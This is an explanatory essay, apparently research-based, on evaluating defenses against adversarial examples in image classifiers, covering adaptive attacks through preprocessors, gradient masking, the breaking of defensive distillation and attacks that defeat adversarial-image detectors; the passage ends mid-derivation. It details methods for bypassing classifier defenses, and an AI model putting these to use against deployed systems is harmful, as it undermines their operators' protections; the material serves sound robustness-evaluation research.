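# Adaptive attacks that backpropagate through the defense, and why robustness is overstated without them

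## How an attack can include or ignore a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the model labels it "gibbon" with high confidence. The idea is older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces it to 1988 and to the linear spam filters of 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness, and that a pattern computed for one network can also fool another trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause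 is linearity. A network adds up thousands of small contributions, so tiny changes that all push the same way can together change its output a lot.

Researchers have proposed many defenses. Some retrain the network, and many add a step before it to clean the input. To test a defense, researchers attack the defended model and count how many test images it still classifies correctly. In an oblivious attack, the tester computes the changed images as if the defense were not there, then tries them on the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack with full knowledge of the defense. The two attacks can give very different counts for the same defense on the same images.

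This problem from the last decade persists. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved" in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and add that many tests of defenses still lack rigor.

### The budget and the search

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. So every test fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than ε, for example 8/255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one may not exceed ε.

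*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that real attackers respect neither limit. It argues for using such budgets anyway because they are well defined, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against messier attacks too. The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attack that exceeds the stated budget may be informative, but it doesn't refute the defense, because the defender never claimed to withstand it.

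The usual way to search inside the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. Take a model, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Let $B$ be the set of all inputs within distance ε of $x$. The attack starts at a random point of $B$ and repeats

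$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\left(x_t + \alpha\, s_t\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $s_t$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the step leads outside the budget, $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns to the nearest point inside it. The direction depends on how the tester measures distance, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out for the general case. With an ℓ∞ budget, $s_t$ is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. With an ℓ2 budget, it is the gradient divided by its length. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer. It is descent on the loss with the sign flipped.)

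To test how good this search is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but said their experiments could not rule out a few isolated inputs with much higher loss.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) checked this with an attack that uses no gradients. The target network had gone through adversarial training, which means training on PGD's own adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is decent evidence that PGD finds most adversarial examples on a network of that kind when it follows the right gradient, but most of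 the trouble with defenses comes from cases where it follows the wrong one.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. Testers often use one fixed configuration of PGD, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that the resulting figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

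What a reader wants to know is something different: for what share of the test inputs does *no* allowed change cause an error? Write $h$ for the model, defense and all, and $A(x_i)$ for the input that attack $A$ produces from test input $x_i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[h(x')=y_i]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \ \le\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(A(x_i))=y_i]}_{\text{robust accuracy under } A}.$$

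The left side uses the worst allowed change for each input, while the right side uses the change the attack produces. A minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any member of the set, so the inequality holds for every attack that stays within budget. Even for an attack that returns each image unchanged, the right side is a valid upper bound, equal to the clean accuracy. Taking the worst result for each input across several attacks tightens the bound, but the left side may still be lower.

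Ordinary test accuracy, estimated from a random sample of images, may be too high or too low, and a larger sample shrinks the error. Robust accuracy errs only by being too high, as Uesato and colleagues point out, and running the same attack on ten times as many images doesn't reduce that error. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. A model can score well because it has few adversarial examples or because the attack misses many of them, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

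Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way around a defense, while the defender must show that no attack succeeds. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy, and someone finds an attack within the same budget that leaves 20%. The claim is then false, and the true figure is at most 20%. If fifty more attacks had instead failed to get below 60%, the claim would look more plausible but still be unproven.

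The alternative to testing with attacks is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer. Such proofs give a lower bound on robustness. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that they mostly required networks designed for the purpose, and that each proof covered only specific inputs. In 2025 NIST still listed reduced accuracy and heavy computation among their drawbacks. Most published robustness figures therefore come from attacks and depend heavily on which attack was used.

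### What the attacker knows

Researchers in this field usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model, its weights and the defense, but not the random draws that a randomized defense makes at test time.

The assumption that an attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on keeping the system secret, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key must be secret, and it is easy to change. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, even when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Once a defense is published, attackers can learn how it works. Robustness to an attacker who knows everything also implies robustness to one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

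A defender may still keep information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

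Assuming a weaker attacker can be fair when access is limited, for instance when a model sits behind a web service that returns only labels. Criminals may also be much less sophisticated than researchers. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimizing anything. The detector's operator has good reason to measure how well it copes with blurring, and can publish the result as long as it labels the figure as robustness to blurring.

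Carlini and colleagues reject the step from "attackers cannot see the weights" to "attackers do not know there is a defense". They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense, and regard surviving such attackers as the bare minimum. This seems right for any claim about robustness. A test that assumes oblivious attackers can accurately represent current attackers, but it stops being accurate once bypassing the defense is worth someone's effort.

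### The factor that goes missing

Many defenses have the form $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a step that processes the image first, such as a denoiser, with $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker needs to know how the loss of this whole pipeline responds to changes in the input $x$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;=\; J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

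This is the end-to-end gradient. Its right-hand factor describes how the *cleaned* image should change to fool the classifier. The matrix $J_g(x)$, the Jacobian of the defense, contains the sensitivity of each output pixel of $g$ to each input pixel. Multiplying by its transpose converts the desired change in the cleaned image into a change to the original image that accounts for the defense's effect.

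An oblivious attack follows $\nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, which omits the factor $J_g$. The remaining factor is also slightly off, because the attack evaluates it at $x$ while the classifier in the defended system receives $g(x)$. If $g$ suppresses some directions of change almost completely and lets others through, an attacker unaware of this may well use most of the budget on changes that never reach the classifier. The defended model then classifies the resulting input correctly, and the tester records a high robust accuracy.

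If $g$ consists of differentiable operations, including it takes the tester very little effort, because standard software applies the chain rule through the whole pipeline. Athalye and colleagues remark that this is often enough to defeat a defense that uses a smooth preprocessor. Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to include every component in the attack if at all possible, especially preprocessing. Other defenses sit inside the network or after it. The chain-rule product then has different factors, but the tester still has to differentiate the same system whose accuracy is reported.

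### A worked example in two coordinates

The effect already appears in a system small enough to check by hand. Let the classifier's margin be

$$m(u) = 4u_1 + 3u_2,$$

where a positive margin means a correct answer. The defense shrinks the first coordinate tenfold, $g(x) = (x_1/10,\ x_2)$, so the defended margin is $0.4x_1 + 3x_2$. The input is $(0.25,\ 0.8)$, and the attacker may move it a Euclidean distance of 1. Before any attack the bare margin is $1 + 2.4 = 3.4$ and the defended one is $0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5$.

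The oblivious attacker uses the bare classifier's gradient, $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. To lower the margin as fast as possible, the attacker moves one unit in the opposite direction, along $(-0.8, -0.6)$, and lands on $(-0.55,\ 0.2)$. The attack succeeds on the bare classifier, where the margin falls from 3.4 to −1.6. On the defended one, the margin is still positive, at $-0.22 + 0.6 = 0.38$, so the tester counts the input as robust.

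The adaptive attacker uses the end-to-end gradient. The Jacobian of $g$ has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal, and multiplying it into $(4, 3)$ gives $(0.4, 3)$, whose length is about 3.03. Because the defense shrinks changes to the first coordinate, the attacker puts nearly all of the perturbation into the second. The defended margin falls by 3.03, to about −0.53, and the answer is wrong.

| Attack | Input after the attack | Bare margin | Defended margin |
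|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.25, 0.80) | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Oblivious | (−0.55, 0.20) | −1.6 | 0.38 |
| End-to-end | (0.12, −0.19) | −0.10 | −0.53 |

More computation would not have helped the oblivious attacker. The bare margin has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD ends at the same point after a thousand steps as after one. The attack's direction is about 45 degrees away from the one that lowers the defended margin fastest, so it lowers that margin only 70% as fast as possible.

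For a linear margin, the shortest distance to an error is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. Without the defense, this distance is $3.4/5 = 0.68$. With it, the distance is $2.5/3.03 \approx 0.83$, an improvement of about 21%. An oblivious attacker who keeps moving in the same direction lowers the defended margin by 2.12 per unit of distance and so needs a distance of $2.5/2.12 \approx 1.18$. Measured by this attack, the improvement would be 73%, about 3.4 times the real one. The input would also be wrongly judged robust at every budget between 0.83 and 1.18. Below that range no adversarial example exists, and above it the oblivious attack also succeeds.

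The example depends on the Euclidean budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, and $(4, 3)$ and $(0.4, 3)$ have the same signs, so both attackers would take the same step and there would be no gap between them. In a linear system under that budget, the oblivious attacker takes the wrong step only if the defense flips the sign of some gradient components, not if it just shrinks them. A neural denoiser can easily flip signs because each output pixel depends on many input pixels.

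### The same gap in real networks

This problem had already appeared in 2014, within a year of the first results on deep networks. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder, a network whose output is an image of the same size as its input, to turn small adversarial images of handwritten digits back into the originals. Using it as a filter reduced one convolutional classifier's error rate on adversarial digits from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

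Then they treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and computed new adversarial examples for the pair. These needed an average distortion of 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone. The other three classifiers they tested showed the same pattern, with distortions at most slightly over half the original size. The autoencoder therefore made the classifier easier to fool for an attacker who knew about the defense, whereas the two-coordinate defense helped a little. Both defenses did very well in the oblivious test. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder added blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about the classification task. They also concluded that, for any preprocessing, an attacker can backpropagate the error through the added function and find new adversarial examples.

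Researchers continued to test defenses with attacks that ignored them. In 2017, a denoiser by Liao and colleagues won a competition of defenses at the conference then called NIPS, with strong results against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they would face. Liao and colleagues also reported a "white-box" evaluation, but it used a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and tried on another. They had computed the attack on the classifier without the denoiser.

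When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the defended model kept 75% accuracy. Because the denoiser is differentiable from end to end, they could also run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. In the inequality, both figures are valid upper bounds on the same quantity, but only the 0% bound is useful.

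### When the end-to-end gradient is no help either

Including the defense is necessary, but a tester can do it faithfully and still get a misleading robustness figure. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain why with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image slightly changes those percentages, and the gradient shows which changes favor "cat". If the same model outputs only the word "airplane", a tiny change to the image no longer changes the output. The gradient is then zero, and a gradient-based attack can't use it to find changes that favor "cat". The model still assigns every image to the same class as before, so it makes all the same errors.

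This condition is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients do not lead to them. The factor $J_g$ in the chain-rule formula can be the cause. If $g$ rounds pixel values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product. A tester who ignores such a defense may then do better than one who differentiates through it literally, because the gradient computed without $g$ can still point in roughly the right direction instead of being zero.

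JPEG compression involves rounding, so it has no usable derivative for an attack to follow. Uesato and colleagues put it in front of an ImageNet classifier and measured 15% accuracy under a transfer attack from the undefended model. When they instead estimated the slope by evaluating the complete pipeline at pairs of nearby points in random directions and comparing the outputs, accuracy fell to 0%. An attack can therefore include a defense without differentiating it exactly, as long as its search responds to the defended model's outputs. Attacks can also include a defense by using BPDA, which runs the real defense forwards and a differentiable stand-in backwards, or EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws of a randomized defense. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the literature, lists gradient masking as unsettled, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomized,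 multimodal and agentic systems.

A tester can look for signs that an attack is too weak. More knowledge or a larger budget should never hurt an attacker, so Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, or when accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term, reports an example of the first of these symptoms. The attackers queried a model, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. Against a model trained on adversarial changes of size 0.15, a direct gradient attack of size 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while the examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. The substitute attack used less information but succeeded nearly four times as often, which makes sense only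 if the model's own gradient pointed the direct attack in the wrong direction. A model trained on changes of size 0.3 did not show this symptom. Both attacks almost always failed at size 0.3, and at size 0.4 the direct attack succeeded on 29.56% of inputs, compared with 10.30% for the substitute attack.

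## Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017

Defensive distillation changes how the defender trains the network and adds no separate component that a tester could leave out, so an attack that differentiates through the finished network also differentiates through the whole defense. The attack its inventors used in 2015 did this and still succeeded less than 1% of the time. In 2016, a small correction to the attack raised its success rate to 96%.

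### Two networks and a temperature

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities, and it can include a temperature $T$:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

Normally $T = 1$. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, and a lower one pushes the top class's probability towards 1. Because $T$ divides every logit equally, it never changes which class is most probable.

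Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small one on the probabilities that a large one outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the correct labels, with a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
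2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

They had two reasons to expect robustness. The soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, which should stop the second network from fitting its training images too tightly. The other reason concerns sensitivity to small changes. Differentiating the softmax gives

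$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

so for fixed logits, a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. The factor $1/T$ disappears when the network goes into use at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues believed that the low sensitivity would remain "encoded in the weights", though they said this needed further formal analysis.

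The argument assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. A network trained at temperature $T$ can produce the same probabilities as an ordinary one by making its logits $T$ times larger, which cancels the $1/T$ and leaves the larger scale in the weights.

### The original test

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image.

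On MNIST the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts without distillation, 24.67% at $T = 5$ and 0.45% at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Since 0.45% is about 4 attempts out of 900, the attack failed in all nine attempts on at least 96 of the 100 digits.

They also estimated how much of an image an attacker must change on average, and found that distillation raised this from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST. The second figure is suspiciously close to the 14.3% cutoff, and when nearly every attempt fails, such an average seems to reflect mostly the point at which the attack stops.

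The paper conceded that other attacks might still work. But it described the existing attacks as approximately optimal regardless of the model, and said of an attacker who knows about the defense that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

### Why the attack failed

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each image (the L1 norm). The mean was 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$.

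If an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 3 higher than the wrong class, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.05, which leaves a usable gradient. If distillation at $T = 100$ stretches that lead to 300, the wrong class has a probability of $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$, at temperature 1. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

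The 2015 paper reported that at $T = 100$, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took the smaller gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother.

Papernot's team used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes two pixels at a time. For each pair, it computes $\alpha$, the effect on the target class's score, and $\beta$, the combined effect on all the other scores. Among pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, it picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. As first published, JSMA computes these effects on the logits. The team privately told Carlini and Wagner that it had used the softmax probabilities instead when attacking distilled networks, so vanishing gradients explain the 0.45% success rate.

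The logit version also fails, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to how it ranks pixels. It treats all logit changes as equally important, although raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the output, while lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 has a large one. The attack may therefore reject a useful pixel because of its effect on an irrelevant class. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw.

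That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pair's score by 10,000 without changing the ranking. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another, which their average size doesn't measure.

### Dividing by T

The repair is to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax and to differentiate the resulting probabilities:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big).$$

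In the two-class example, the lead of 300 becomes 3 again and the gradient returns. $\hat F$ and the deployed network rank the classes identically, so any image that fools one also fools the other.

Carlini and Wagner made two smaller changes. They scored pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of the product. Since the ten probabilities always add up to 1, this selects the pixel that most increases the target's probability. They also searched single pixels instead of pairs, which reduced the search's computation by a factor of 768.

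On MNIST at $T = 100$, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Robust accuracy under this attack was thus at most 3.6%.

The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed more pixels, an average of 45 compared with 36.4 on the distilled network. This doesn't establish that distillation makes a network weaker. Carlini and Wagner call the comparison "not an entirely fair" one, because they had modified the attack to succeed more often against distilled networks. Comparing each network under the attack that suits it is more informative. In the 2015 paper, the original attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on the ordinary network, practically the same as the modified attack's 96.4% on the distilled one.

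The 2015 attack included every factor in the chain rule, unlike an oblivious attack on a preprocessor, which omits the preprocessor's derivative. Defensive distillation is built into the network's weights, and it makes the softmax's derivative so small that the whole gradient vanishes. An attack must correct the gradient's scale to account for this, so a requirement only to differentiate through every component would not have ruled out the 2015 test.

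### An attack that skips the softmax

A month later the same pair published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen target class $t$. In the Euclidean version they minimize

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

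The function $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confident the final mistake must be, and the attack searches for a suitable $c$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the gradient of $f$ 100 times larger without changing its direction, and a smaller $c$ compensates, so the attack needs no correction for temperature. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst of the seven objectives compared.

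This attack and its two variants for other distance measures succeeded on 100% of images, on both datasets, with and without distillation at $T = 100$. An attack counted as successful however much it changed the image, so the distances matter more than the success rate. The table gives the average distances for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
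|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%. But the largest pixel change was still only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the common budget of 8/255, and the 80% rise is far smaller than the roughly ninefold improvement the 2015 paper had reported on MNIST. Raising the temperature didn't help either, since its correlation with the average Euclidean distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

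Transfer attacks avoid the gradient problem. Adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence ($\kappa = 40$) also fooled the distilled network every time. Papernot's own team reported a similar result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. A direct one-step gradient attack failed on distilled networks, while examples computed on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature they tried. The paper reported the same symptom of gradient masking for adversarial training.

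### The one-step attack

In July 2016, the same month as the first break, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stops the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once by a fixed amount. On MNIST, the method's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at $T = 100$. This was another existing attack, and they did not adjust it for the defense. But Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still resists this method after division by $T$, and that they could not explain why.

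*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) partly explains why distillation hinders untargeted attacks more than targeted ones. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $P_i - y_i$, the class's probability minus its label. The goal of an untargeted attack is to raise the loss for the correct class. On a distilled network that class has $P \approx 1$ and $y = 1$, so the derivative is about zero. The goal of a targeted attack is to lower the loss for some other class, which has $P \approx 0$ and, for the purposes of the attack, $y = 1$. The derivative is then about −1, close to its maximum magnitude. In experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, a targeted one-step attack beat distillation at $T = 30$ with no correction for temperature.

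This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 account, in which the fast gradient sign method also has a target but still finds gradients of zero. The discrepancy may come from the software. A program that computes the probability and then its logarithm can round the probability to zero and lose the gradient, while one that combines the two steps gets a gradient of −1. That still wouldn't explain why dividing by $T$ didn't help.

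Katzir and Elovici also trained a single network at high temperature, with no teacher and no soft labels, and ran it at temperature 1. It matched full defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack. This is strong evidence that the protection came from the scale of the logits and that the soft labels contributed little. Their broader claim, that a network immune to targeted attacks would be unable to learn, seems too strong, because a network can have a large gradient towards a wrong class and still have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

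### The 2017 extension

Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defense's inventors, accepted the criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), writing that the defense "can now be evaded" by both transfer attacks and optimization attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed its weakness against optimization attacks to gradient masking, meaning that the defense destroys the gradients that earlier attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error".

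The new version of defensive distillation keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network processes each training image 20 times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and the spread of the resulting logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the first network was uncertain. An extra term in the training loss is meant to help against very small changes to the input.

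The new network's clean accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It either recovered the right class or flagged an outlier for a large share of adversarial examples from two older attacks, as long as the Euclidean distance stayed below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded for some settings of $\kappa$, between 2 and 2.5.

This time Papernot and McDaniel checked for gradient masking. They computed attacks on substitute networks, some with the defense and some without, and found error rates similar to those of direct attacks. This makes it less likely that the 2015 failure recurred, but all three attacks already existed, and none was designed around the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

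### The same effect since then

High logits have continued to make classifiers look more robust than they are. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a film review classifier to make it extremely confident, without retraining it. Accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, although every prediction on unmodified text stayed the same. Some adversarial training methods unintentionally had a similar effect. An attacker can undo most of the gain by readjusting the temperature, and Raina, Tan and colleagues urge testers to make this adjustment in every robustness evaluation.

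Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, present robustness to untargeted attacks as a surprising benefit of training at high temperature. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and attacked it at temperature 1 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the training temperature was 100, accuracy was 94.29% under 20 steps of PGD but 37.32% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They acknowledge that the method gives no robustness to targeted attacks.

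In their results, the protection also appears suddenly. Accuracy under PGD was 0.56% at a training temperature of 10 and 91.09% at 30, while accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rose only from 39.79% to 43.35%. Rounding would produce this kind of jump, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component under this budget. A component can therefore shrink enormously without affecting the attack until the computer rounds it to zero.

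## Ten detectors of adversarial images, 2017

Defensive distillation was supposed to make a network classify altered images correctly. No defense had managed this by 2017, and several teams tried to detect altered images and refuse to classify them, which sounds easier. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face recognition system that has a person check an identity when it detects a possible attack.

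A detector gives each image a suspicion score, and the system rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold. The attacker must find one small change that both makes the classifier give a wrong label and keeps the score below the threshold. Any useful threshold also causes false alarms by rejecting some unmodified images. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every image catches every attack.

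Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and concluded that none withstands an attacker who knows about it. They used their 2016 attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that succeeds, measured by Euclidean distance, so most of their results are average distances. The more a defense increases that distance, the more it helps.

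### What the detectors look for

Three of the ten detectors train a neural network to recognize adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues added an "adversarial" output to the classifier itself and retrained it (*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones (*Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, 2017). Metzen's team attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

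Another three rely on principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noticed in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the last components, along which ordinary images barely vary. Li and Li applied PCA to the values inside the network. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first few components. The study counts this last method among the ten, though it is not really a detector.

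Two detectors use other statistics. Grosse's team also proposed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which checks whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. It can detect an attack but can't identify which images are adversarial. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) uses kernel density estimation to measure how close an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer are to those of training images from the class the network assigned it.

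The last two detectors, which the study calls normalization, alter the network or the image and check whether the answer changes. Feinman's team switched off random neurons (dropout), ran the network many times and rejected images on which the answers varied. Li and Li blurred each image with a 3-by-3 average. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a similar later detector, "The Odds are Odd", which compares a network's logits on an image with its logits on noisy copies of that image.

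### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker, a division they took from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the bare classifier. This is the oblivious attack.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool both. This is the adaptive white-box attack.
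- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), still uses these terms to sort attackers. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. Otherwise the result is predictable, because an attacker with partial knowledge of the detector will succeed if one with no knowledge does, and fail if one with full knowledge does.

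### Joining the classifier and the detector

On MNIST, the two simplest second-network detectors look excellent at first. Carlini and Wagner trained both on examples from their own attack, then used new images to attack the classifier alone. Grosse's detector, which adds an extra class for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of the attacks, and half of the rest were still classified correctly. Gong's detector, a separate network, caught 98%.

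An attacker with full knowledge of Grosse's version can use the usual attack, because the detector is one more output of the network. The attacker runs it on the retrained network with one of the ten digits as the target. The attack succeeded every time, with an average distance of 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended classifier.

Grosse and colleagues had also attacked their retrained network directly, and reported that it flagged at least 99.8% of images from the fast gradient sign method and 83.8% from JSMA. The detection rate for the fast gradient sign method was probably so high partly because that attack has no target class. It pushes an image away from its correct class without steering it away from the "adversarial" class, where the network has learned to put such images.

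Gong's detector is a separate network, so the classifier's output doesn't depend on it as it would on a preprocessor. Even an exact gradient of the classifier therefore contains no information about how to avoid rejection, and the attacker has to include the detector in the loss.

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the classifier's logits, and let $d(x)$ be the detector's raw score, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "ordinary". Carlini and Wagner built a single function with $N+1$ classes:

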